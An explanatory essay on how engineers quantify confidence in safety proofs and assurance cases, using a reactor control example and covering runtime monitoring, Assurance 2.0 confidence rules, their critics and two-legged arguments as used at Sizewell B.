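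However, a proof can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the plant needs an accident probability below 10⁻⁶ per insertion. Without a proof, engineers would need about 4.6 million trials without an accident. Now suppose they have a proof that harm is impossible if the model is adequate, and good reasons to think that at most one departure in a thousand leads to an accident (h ≤ 10⁻³). They then only need to show that departures happen less than once in a thousand insertions, which takes 4,603 trials. The reduction depends entirely on h being low, so the evidence for that must be as strong as the evidence from the millions of trials it replaces.

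As with the pendulum data, these numbers hold only if the trials resemble future use. Suppose the engineers ran every trial in summer, and 1% of insertions in service will happen with coolant much colder than any they tested. The trials contain no evidence about those insertions. If the model fails on all of them, the overall departure rate could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the 0.1% limit the trials seemed to establish. The trials are also weak evidence if the operators later change the controller, or if the instruments can't detect a departure.

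Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what developers can achieve, and more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. Their *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) recalls that requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour prompted that work. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for electronic safety systems highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, yet recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

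The same arithmetic applies to experts. An engineer would need 4,603 claims that she calls 99.9% certain, all of them true, to show with 99% confidence that such claims fail less than once in a thousand times. Few people will ever judge that many models and learn the outcomes, so an expert's track record alone can't justify putting δ at 0.1%.

### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

Trials before service can't include conditions that arise only later, but the machine can check the model as those conditions occur. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives this check from the model as a formula relating each state the sensors measure to the next. If two successive measurements satisfy the formula, the step between them is consistent with the model. If they don't, the machine has departed from the model and a simpler backup controller takes over.

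For the reactor, the check would compare two successive readings of the temperature and the rod's position. If the rod should have moved a tenth of its length between readings but moved only half as far, the model's assumption about its speed is false. Mitsch and Platzer's main result is that the derivation of the formula is itself a proof, so engineers don't have to write the check by hand and hope that it matches the model. ModelPlex also checks each command before the machine carries it out. The guarantee still depends on the sensors, and it covers only departures from the model that appear in their measurements.

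Some assumptions can't be checked with a plain yes or no, such as the assumption that a camera image resembles the images on which engineers tested a neural network. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin et al., 2022) uses monitors that each estimate the probability that one assumption holds. It specifies which combination of assumptions the proof needs, then combines the probabilities accordingly. In two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. However, the calibration relies on past data, so it may fail in unfamiliar conditions, when operators need it most.

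A warning also has to come early enough to prevent the damage. Suppose the rod jams halfway in, as in the earlier example, and the plant has an emergency coolant that stops the heating two units of time after someone releases it. The core passes 550 degrees about 0.2 units after the jam, 555 degrees after 2.4 units, and 560, where the metal weakens, after 4.2. A monitor that raises the alarm at 550 degrees, the limit in the proof, leaves about four units, which is enough time for the coolant to work. If the engineers set the alarm to 555 degrees to avoid false alarms, only 1.8 units remain, so the monitor still detects every jam but the coolant acts too late to prevent the damage. A thermometer that reads five degrees too low has the same effect, because an alarm set to 550 then sounds at 555.

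In the formula for total risk, a monitor reduces only the term δh. Let d be the share of that term that the monitor removes by detecting the error in time for a response that works. Then

P(harm) = (1 − δ)ε + (1 − d)δh

If the monitor and the response together succeed 90% of the time (d = 90%), the risk from model error falls tenfold. Reducing it a hundredfold requires d to be 99%.

The share d refers only to errors that would otherwise cause harm, and it can be very different from the share of all errors. In the reactor example, four fifths of the 5% model doubt concerned a slow rod, which is harmless, and one fifth concerned a jammed rod, which causes damage. A monitor that catches every slow rod in time but only half of the jams detects 90% of the model errors but only halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%.

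Engineers can estimate d by deliberately causing faults and checking whether the monitor and the response handle them. The calculation is the same as for the trials. If the monitor and the response handle all 44 faults in a test, the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than one in ten faults would go unhandled. Handling all 459 faults in a larger test would support a bound of one in a hundred. These bounds apply only to faults like the ones the engineers caused.

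False alarms can outweigh the benefit. In the plant example, the total risk was 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per year, almost all of it from model error. A monitor with d = 90% would reduce this to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But suppose the monitor shuts the plant down by mistake twice a year, and each emergency shutdown has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. The shutdowns add 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so the plant is about twice as dangerous with the monitor as without it.

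## Confidence arguments in assurance cases

The estimates behind an assurance case come from many people, and whoever approves the plant has to find out what those people doubted and why they went ahead. Many cases make this hard by mixing statements about the plant, such as "the rod keeps the core from overheating", with statements about the evidence, such as "a competent team timed the rod". In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) proposed putting the two kinds of statement in separate but linked arguments.

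### Separating safety from confidence

The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and how its design controls each hazard. The *confidence argument* gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Without this separation, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, people put anything that might bear on safety into one argument, which grows until its weak points are easy to overlook.

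Hawkins and colleagues draw safety arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram in which boxes contain claims and lines connect each claim to whatever supports it. Each line represents an assertion that could be false, such as that some claims are enough to support a larger one (an inference), that a document describes the right circumstances (a context), or that a piece of evidence supports a claim (a solution). They mark each line with a small black rectangle, called an *assurance claim point*, and write a piece of the confidence argument for that assertion.

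A short safety argument for the reactor with one rod could have the top claim that the core will not cause harm by overheating. The claim that the core never passes 550 degrees supports it, with the world model attached as context and the proof as evidence. The argument has three assurance claim points, which match the three doubts the assessor added up earlier.

| Line in the diagram | What it asserts | Doubt |
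|---|---|---|
| From the 550-degree claim to the top claim (inference) | Staying below 550 degrees is enough to prevent harm | 2% |
| From the 550-degree claim to the world model (context) | The equation, rod and thermometer match this plant | 5% |
| From the 550-degree claim to the proof (solution) | The proof is valid and is about this controller | 0.1% |

The world model needs the longest confidence argument. It has to show that the model is trustworthy, meaning free of mistakes such as a wrongly copied rod speed, and that it is appropriate, meaning that it covers what this particular core can do. The part about appropriateness might look like this:

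- The model covers everything this core can do that bears on the 550-degree limit.
  - There are good grounds to believe this, because the rod stayed within the model in 4,603 test insertions.
  - The engineers have looked for gaps in their knowledge and found one, which is that every test used warm coolant.
  - The gap is acceptable, for at least one of two reasons.
    - The rod is unlikely to be slow in cold coolant, because its manufacturer has tested the same drive at lower temperatures.
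    - The controller starts the rod at 546 degrees, so the core would stay below 550 even if the rod took twice as long.

Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an *assurance deficit*. It shows where evidence against the claim might be found, but isn't itself such evidence. The assessor can then estimate how likely it is that the rod would be too slow if somebody timed it in cold coolant, and her estimate is one contribution to δ.

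Their example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a document describing its design. A word processor might have corrupted the document, or a patient might have altered the pump so that the document no longer describes it. They answer that tests of the actual pump would reveal an error in the document, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect tampering.

When a deficit is too serious to accept, engineers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or collect more evidence for the confidence argument. For the rod, they could install a hardware backup, forbid operation with cold coolant, or time the rod in cold coolant. Hawkins and colleagues recommend matching the effort to the risk, since nobody can remove every deficit. They report that safety arguments became clearer and smaller, but their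 experience is preliminary.

Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, points out in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that people can interpret GSN's context boxes in several ways, which may lead to misplaced confidence. Suppose an engineer attaches "reactor equation, version 3" to the claim about 550 degrees. One reviewer may read this as a claim that the equation fits the plant, while another may read it as a note about which equation the proof used, in which case nobody has claimed that it fits.

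*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) extends the scheme to cover a system after it enters service. It adds a separate argument about operation, tied to the design-time argument at *operational claim points*. For the reactor, this argument could cover whether operators keep the coolant within the tested range.

### Sideclaims and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

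Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, which expresses these conditions as claims that are either true or false. A step in the argument derives a parent claim from one or more *subclaims*, and a *sideclaim* states the conditions that make the step sound.

For the reactor, the parent claim is that the real core never passes 550 degrees. The subclaim, which the proof supports, is that the core in the model never passes 550 degrees. The sideclaim is that the model is adequate for this limit. The sideclaim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can't mistake it for a note about which equation the proof used.

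A sideclaim is logically just another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep it separate because the conditions it states are often the main source of remaining doubt. Their examples include whether a model is faithful, whether tools are qualified and whether a list is complete.

People challenge the case as they write it by proposing *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. "Nobody has timed the rod in cold coolant" is a defeater for the reactor's sideclaim. The engineers may answer it with new tests or a new design. Otherwise, they can record it as a *residual doubt* only if they show that the risk is negligible. Many small doubts can add up to a serious one. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but a hundred might not.

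The case is complete when it is *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Its conclusion still isn't certain. Engineers may have good reasons to design for only two simultaneous faults, and three may occur anyway. The standard also depends on what people at the time find credible. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test presumably saw no credible reason to revise their predicted yield, because they didn't realise that lithium-7 mattered.

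In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the argument is logically valid and that the evidence supports its premises. They then examine the defeaters, and only after that estimate a numerical confidence in each claim.

### Rules for combining confidence

Confidence enters the argument through the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what engineers measured ("the rod took at most one unit of time in all 4,603 tests") from the useful claim they draw from it ("the rod always takes at most one unit"). The assessor estimates the probability of the useful claim C given the measurement E, written P(C | E). She also checks that the evidence can tell a true claim from a false one, for instance with the measure

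log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

If the timer stops automatically after one unit, it shows at most one unit whether the rod is fast or slow. The two probabilities are then equal and the measure is zero, so even thousands of such timings would provide no evidence.

The assessor then works from the bottom of the argument to the top, combining her confidence in the subclaims at each step. Bloomfield and Rushby used to always multiply the confidences or add the doubts. They no longer recommend this as a general method because confidence keeps falling as the assessor moves up the argument, largely regardless of its content. The right rule for a step depends on why it has several subclaims.

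The following table applies four of their rules to three subclaims with confidences c₁ = 90%, c₂ = 85% and c₃ = 80%. The doubts d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 10%, 15% and 20%.

| Rule | Formula | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | All subclaims must hold, and they may depend on each other in any way | 55% |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All must hold, and they are independent | 61.2% |
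| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(C₂ \| C₁) × P(C₃ \| C₁ and C₂) | All must hold, and each estimate assumes that the earlier subclaims do | 76.1% |
| Weighted partition | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Each subclaim covers its own share of the situations | 86.5% |

The chain uses conditional probabilities of 89% and 95%, and the partition uses weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. When several different arguments each support the whole claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead, which raises confidence.

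Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives the lowest confidence consistent with the individual figures. Confidence is this low when no two subclaims are ever false together. The conditional chain is exact, but someone has to estimate the conditional probabilities.

The weighted partition is the easiest of the four to misuse. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that the rod is fast enough in warm coolant and 80% confident that it is fast enough in cold coolant, and one insertion in ten happens in cold coolant. Their confidence that the rod will be fast enough for the next insertion is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%, or 93.5%. Over a whole year the plant will use both warm and cold coolant, so both claims have to be true, and confidence for the year is between 75% and 80%. Using the average for the year would put the doubt at 6.5% when it is at least 20%.

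Whichever rule she uses, the assessor then multiplies the result by her confidence in the sideclaim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an assessor has 80% confidence in a subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and 95% in the inference between them, which gives 68.4% for the parent claim. For a safety proof, her confidence in the parent claim therefore can't exceed her confidence in the sideclaim about the model. If she is 95% confident in the model, even a perfect proof gives her only 95% for the parent claim.

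### Five assumptions behind one proof

Suppose further testing has reduced the doubts about the reactor proof's five assumptions to 0.5% for the heating rate, 0.2% each for the rod's speed and the thermometer, and 0.05% each for the rod's response to commands and the core's starting state.

The model is adequate if all five hold. The doubts add up to 1.0%, so the assessor can be at least 99.0% confident in the model, however the assumptions depend on each other. If they are independent, she can multiply:

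0.995 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.9995 × 0.9995 ≈ 0.99003

This gives 99.003%. The results differ only by the chance that two or more assumptions fail together, which is tiny when the doubts are small and independent.

If the assumptions tend to fail together, perhaps because the same careless team checked all of them, confidence can be higher still, but it can't exceed 99.5% because the doubt about the heating rate alone is 0.5%. However the assumptions depend on each other, the model doubt stays between 0.5% and 1.0%.

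She should still keep the separate figures, because some failures are more dangerous than others. The following estimates of harm are invented for illustration, and harm again means that the core passes 560 degrees.

| Assumption | Doubt | Probability of harm if it is false | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating rate matches the equation | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Rod takes no more than one unit | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
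| Thermometer is accurate | 0.2% | 20% | 0.04% |
| Rod moves when commanded | 0.05% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Core starts inside the safe region | 0.05% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Total | 1.0% | | 0.15% |

The proof has ε = 0, so the probability of harm is at most 0.15%. The assumption that the rod moves when commanded is a tenth as doubtful as the assumption about the heating rate, but it contributes as much to the risk. Timing the rod further would reduce δ without making the plant safer.

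Bloomfield and Rushby turn confidence in an argument into a figure for risk by using the formula for P(harm) with the earlier estimate of risk in place of h. That estimate was far too low in the search over policies.

### A safety case for a frontier AI model

Small doubts make the choice of rule unimportant, but large ones do not. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within one week. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report describes its three subclaims, with the estimated confidence in each:

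- Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day (48%).
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack (81%).
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false (56%).

At the time, Assurance 2.0 had only two rules for combining estimates, the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts. The doubts here are 52%, 19% and 44%, so the product of the corresponding confidences is about 22%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the second rule gives a confidence of zero. For the same estimates, a plain average of the confidences would have given 62%, and multiplying the doubts would have given a confidence of 96%.

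Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the example and rejected both the average, because the subclaims don't cover separate situations, and multiplying the doubts, because no single subclaim supports the whole claim. Detection, revision and removal all have to work, in that order, so the right rule is the conditional chain. They argue that the wording of the subclaims already makes the estimates conditional, since the five days begin only when someone has detected an attack. On this reading, 22% is exact rather than an approximation that assumes independence.

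This depends on how the people who gave the estimates understood the question. Even though the five-day deadline starts at detection, the 81% may not be the probability that revision works *given that detection works*. A company that detects every attack within a day is probably well run, which should raise confidence in its other procedures too. If the three figures were unconditional, confidence in the whole claim could be anywhere from 0 to 48%.

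The first subclaim requires the monitoring to catch *every* novel attack within a day, so a single attack caught after 30 hours makes the subclaim false, perhaps without harming anyone. Even a figure of 22% therefore doesn't mean there is a 78% chance of disaster.

Barrett and colleagues regard it as an open question whether practical methods can provide the very high confidence that catastrophic harms would require. They think several different arguments for the same claim might help. But any such argument first needs reasons to trust the system, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that it may be infeasible to reconstruct these for a finished AI system, because such systems can lack the structure and design that would provide them.

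### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence. Most of the papers proposing these methods show that the method gives a plausible result for one example. Graydon and Holloway reproduced those examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods. For two of the other three, they had no worked example to reproduce, and the third method's example didn't lend itself to a counterexample.

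One method, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. In its example, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This is convincing only if the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence that it is, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% to 99.9%, and the result rose only to 90.0%. They then lowered it to 0.1%, which means the list almost certainly leaves something out, and the method still gave 86.4%.

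A missing hazard is much like a missing mechanism in a world model. If a missing hazard barely changes the confidence a method assigns, strong evidence that the reactor model is inadequate would barely change it either.

In six of the methods, good evidence for some claims could hide bad evidence for another. One example, with good evidence that engineers had dealt with each of 21 hazards, scored 0.801 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard almost entirely negative, the score fell only to 0.765. If that hazard is a jammed rod, the plant is dangerous even if the engineers have handled the other 20 well.

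Regrouping the hazards also changed the results of three methods. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-handled hazards into one, without changing the system, and report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be an arithmetic error, because it comes from dividing by 21 hazards when only three remain. Dividing by three gives about 0.56, which is a much smaller drop, but regrouping alone shouldn't lower the score.

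Their more general objection is that nobody has shown these methods work. A single plausible example can't establish that a method is reliable, and sound probability theory doesn't guarantee accurate results when people guess the inputs. Only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support. One was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, whose assessments typically differed from the method's results by about one step on a five-point scale. The other was the subject of a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

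Graydon and Holloway suggest more informative tests. A method should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when different people write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Systems rated with high confidence should also have fewer accidents. Passing the first test isn't enough, because a method that always reports "medium confidence" would pass it. Until there is evidence from such tests, Graydon and Holloway see no justification for using these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy.

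### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods use one calculation both to check whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject a case with strong evidence against one hazard claim before doing any calculations. They would also reject a case whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete.

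This deals with extreme cases but not moderate ones. Suppose a step has 20 subclaims, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 70% in the last, and the reviewers accept all 20 as true. An equally weighted average gives 97.6%, which almost hides the weak claim. If all 20 have to hold and are independent, confidence in the step should be about 58%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the product and the sum of doubts as extra checks partly because they are very sensitive to a weak claim.

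Bloomfield and Rushby give a less convincing answer to the problem of regrouping. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived and say that confidence in each smaller claim would be lower, as it would be for a tenth of a test campaign. That may be true of tests, but an engineer can be just as confident about each of ten kinds of weather as about all ten together. Bloomfield and Rushby's own weighted rule provides a better answer, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the original one.

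In the example by Zhao and colleagues, completeness of the hazard list is a sideclaim, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence that the list is complete. If confidence that engineers have dealt with the listed hazards is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. At 0.1% the result would be 0.09%, if reviewers had not already rejected the case.

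These results change as they should when a hazard is missing, but the last one is not a reasonable probability that the system is safe. Someone who distrusts the hazard list hasn't learned that the system is dangerous. By the law of total probability, she should add the chance that the list is incomplete and the system is safe anyway. If she thinks that half of all systems with incomplete lists are safe, her confidence is 84% when she is 85% sure of the list, and about 50% when she is almost sure that it is incomplete. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim therefore gives only the part of her confidence that comes from the argument working as intended. This figure is usually cautious, and it is closest to her total confidence when her confidence in the sideclaim is high.

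The reply also leaves the demand for evidence largely unanswered. Bloomfield and Rushby derive their rules from elementary probability theory and show that the known counterexamples don't defeat them. But they report no trial in which different assessors applied the rules to the same case, and no comparison of the results with accident records. The rules give correct results when the inputs are correct, but nobody has shown that assessors can supply correct inputs.

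### The case for qualitative judgement

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few participants in studies of assurance cases have shown much enthusiasm for these numbers, and that some doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

There are good reasons for this reluctance. An engineer can't work out what to do next from the figure of 95% for the reactor model, but can from "nobody has timed the rod in cold coolant". Hawkins and colleagues also point out that, except for purely statistical evidence, people have to reason in words about the sources of uncertainty before they can put numbers on them. They therefore concentrate on the qualitative argument and leave the numbers to those who find them useful. Graydon and Holloway add that people can trust a precise figure more than a verbal judgement, even when the two are equally well supported.

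The *Challenger* disaster illustrates the danger of relying on numerical risk estimates that don't properly account for unknowns. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's O-rings would behave at low temperatures, but managers relied on such estimates.

Confidence stated in words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. "Sufficient confidence" in the reactor model is similarly ambiguous. The plant in the earlier example needed a model doubt below 0.99% to meet a yearly risk limit of 10⁻⁴, but a regulator can't tell from the phrase whether the assessor meant a doubt of 0.5% or 5%.

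Bloomfield and Rushby use numbers in a supporting role, to compare arguments, find weak claims and decide how much assurance effort to save on less critical systems. Standards already grade systems by how critical they are. The aircraft software standard, for example, has five levels, with the strictest requirements for the most critical functions.

A number or a careful diagram helps little if people write the safety case only to get approval. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, writing the case after the system is finished, and treating it as paperwork. He expects a better process to help more than new notations and tools, and his method has engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe. While they can still change the controller's threshold, the reactor's engineers would ask what could slow the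 rod down.

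## Adding a second argument to the proof

Asking what could slow the rod down will remove some of the doubt about the reactor model, but the engineers can't be sure they have thought of everything. They can also support the safety claim with a second line of argument that might still hold if the model is wrong. Each line of argument is called a *leg*, and an argument with two or more legs is called *multi-legged*. Safety engineers used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence the extra leg adds. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to develop one in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and took it further in a later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004).

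### What each leg contributes

Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a leg as a claim, some evidence, and the assumptions under which the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim about the reactor is that its control system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻³. A demand is an occasion when the core heats up towards its limit, and the system fails if it lets the core overheat.

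In the proof leg, the evidence is a successful proof that the core can't overheat. The assumption is that the world model is adequate and the specification is right. If the assumption holds, the system never fails, which is more than the claim requires. If it doesn't hold, the pfd might still be below 10⁻³, but Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false. If p is the probability that the assumption is false, then

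doubt from the proof leg ≤ p

In the testing leg, the evidence is a series of test demands without a failure. The assumptions are that the tests resemble the demands the system will meet in service, and that they are independent of one another. Even if these hold, a bad system may get through the tests by luck, so some doubt α remains. With p now standing for the doubt about the testing assumptions,

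doubt from the testing leg ≤ α(1 − p) + p

More tests reduce α but do not change p. Suppose the assessor has 10% doubt about the testing assumptions and initially considered every possible pfd equally plausible, so that α matches the usual statistical figures.

| Tests without a failure | α | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2,302 | 10% | 81% |
| 4,603 | 1% | 89.1% |
| 6,905 | 0.1% | 89.9% |
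| Unlimited | 0% | 90% |

The second batch of 2,300 tests adds about 8 percentage points and the third adds less than one. Smaller doubts about the assumptions matter too. If α and p are both 1%, the total doubt is about 2%, twice the doubt from the test results alone.

### A proof and tests together

When the assessor has both legs, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumption is false. The tests then have to support the claim alone. If their assumptions hold, the doubt is α, and if they don't, Bloomfield and Littlewood again treat the claim as false. Write p₁ for the doubt about the proof's assumption and p₂ for the doubt about the tests' assumptions. If the two sets of assumptions are independent,

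doubt from both legs ≤ αp₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate this with all three numbers set to 10%. The tests alone give 81% confidence, the proof alone gives 90%, and the two together give 98.1%.

The figure comes from counting the false claims in 1,000 hypothetical arguments like this one. The proof's assumption is false in 100 of them. In 90 of those 100, the testing assumptions hold, and the claim is false in 9 of the 90. In the other 10, the testing assumptions are also false, and all 10 claims count as false. That makes 19 false claims in 1,000.

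The resulting 98.1% confidence is higher than the 90% these tests could give on their own, even if the assessor were certain of the tests' assumptions. In this calculation, the tests reduce the probability that the claim is false if the model is inadequate, from an assumed 100% to 19%. The formula keeps the doubt about the model at 10%, although a long run of clean tests should reduce that too. The remaining 1.9% is doubt about the claim, not the probability of an accident.

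A single test failure would greatly reduce confidence, because the proof implies that the system never fails. With 4,603 clean tests, the two legs together give 98.9% confidence. If the system fails a test, the proof leg adds no confidence, and the engineers have only the tests. A longer run of about 6,600 demands can bring α back to 1%, but with 10% doubt about the testing assumptions, confidence is only 89.1%. Even that may be too high, since engineers who see a failure that the proof ruled out may have misunderstood other things too.

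### When the assumptions fail together

The 98.1% figure depends on the two sets of assumptions being independent, and Bloomfield and Littlewood think it would be naive to take this for granted. For example, if engineers found that their tests didn't represent real use, they would have reason to suspect they had also misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the formal specification.

Let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. For a proof and tests, without assuming independence, the formula becomes

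doubt from both legs ≤ α(p₁ − r) + r

Bloomfield and Littlewood vary r in a different example, where both legs of the argument are tests. They treat two sound testing legs as no better than one, so the doubt is at most α(1 − r) + r. The table shows their results beside the same calculation for a proof and tests. In every case, α and the doubt about each leg's assumptions are both 10%.

| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Two testing legs | Proof and tests |
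|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% | 98.55% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81% | 90% |

In the last row, the second leg adds nothing, so two testing legs are no better than one, and a proof with tests is no better than the proof alone. If an assessor reports 98.1% confidence when r is really 5%, the doubt she reports is about a third of what it should be.

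Bloomfield and Littlewood make a slip in deriving the figures for two testing legs. They suppose that the two sets of assumptions never hold at the same time, which is impossible if each has a 90% chance of holding, because the chance that both hold is then at least 80%. This doesn't change the figures, because the same formula follows from treating two sound legs as no better than one. That treatment is very cautious. If two sound testing legs made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2% instead of 89.1% when the two sets of assumptions are independent.

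Engineers can try to choose legs with different weaknesses, so that both fail together less often than independent legs would. The row for 0.5% represents this case. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect a drawback, because each leg might have to rest on weaker assumptions and would then need more evidence to support the same claim. They also warn against expecting too much of diversity, because the error ranges for physical constants were too narrow even though physicists all over the world checked each other's work.

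An assessor cannot determine r for her plant from any of this. Littlewood and Wright later studied the question with a Bayesian network in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (2007).

### Two-legged cases in practice

Regulators and standards bodies adopted two-legged arguments before anyone had worked out this theory. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite the 1997 issue of UK Defence Standard 00-55, which covers safety-critical software in defence equipment. In that standard, one leg relies on logical proof and the other on statistical analysis, as in the reactor example.

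The standard was still in development in June 1989, when Britain was designing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the government let the Central Electricity Generating Board decide whether to use the standard there. The case for Sizewell B's protection software had a different pair of legs. Experts had to judge both, which Bloomfield and Littlewood describe as indirect evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and direct evaluation of the finished system.

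The nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until it had an acceptable safety case. According to a minister's answer in October 1991 (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the "special case procedure" behind these demands, which the inspectorate had developed because software-based protection systems were so hard to assess. Part of the direct evaluation was static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it (Ward, 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*). *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to use a representative set of the protection equipment for the tests.

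The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates Britain's nuclear plants, still asks for two legs. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls them *production excellence* and *independent confidence building*. The developers have to show that they followed good practice from specification to installation. A team independent of the suppliers then has to examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. According to ONR, the second leg for the UK EPR reactor design's protection system covered statistical testing, static analysis and checks on the compiler.

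Formal proof can appear in either leg. For example, the guide suggests that engineers translate the installed machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, possibly by mathematical proof. They may do this as part of production or the independent checks. Such a proof shows that the installed program matches its specification, but not that the specification suits the plant.

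A stronger first leg may justify asking for less from the second, but ONR wants both to be sound. If the independent checks turn up many faults, the developers have to correct them, review the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

ONR also limits the pfd anyone can claim for a computer-based system. Without a robust justification, inspectors expect claims no better than about 0.3. With both legs in place, the lowest pfd anyone can claim for a single system is 10⁻⁴, however good the evidence looks, though ONR accepts that better techniques might one day justify a lower figure.

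To get below 10⁻⁴, a plant needs a second protection system. This differs from a second argument about the same system, but both raise the problem of independence. Sizewell B needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷ for its protection as a whole, which the designers got by multiplying 10⁻³ for the computer-based system by 10⁻⁴ for a simple hardware system. The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge, Bloomfield and others, 1998) describes claims of extremely high reliability as unbelievable when those claims assume that two software systems are completely independent. ONR regards the question as still open, so it normally expects the second system to be simple hardware. In its assessment of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, ONR says a hardwired second system reinforces current good practice.

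### When doubt about independence is counted as doubt about everything

Assurance 2.0 has a rule for arguments like these. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run, such as leftovers from debugging. A fault might set them running with unpredictable results. Suppose tests give 95% confidence in this claim and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts:

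0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

This leaves 99.5% confidence. The rule agrees with Bloomfield and Littlewood's result for the reactor, where multiplying a 10% doubt from the proof by a 19% doubt from the tests gives 1.9%.

But the assessor may not be sure that the two legs are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby state independence as a sideclaim and multiply the combined confidence of 99.5% by the confidence in that sideclaim. If the assessor is 90% confident in it, the result is 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

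The figure is well below the 95% that the tests gave alone, and slightly below the 90% from static analysis. By this calculation, an assessor who already had the tests would lose more than five percentage points of confidence if a static analysis also succeeded. The second leg would raise her confidence only if she were more than about 95.5% sure that it was independent of the first.

As with the incomplete hazard list, the multiplication leaves out the chance that the claim is true even though the sideclaim is false. If the assessor would still have 95% confidence from the tests when the legs are not independent, her total confidence is at least

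0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99.05%

So 10% doubt about independence should cost her half a percentage point at most, not ten.

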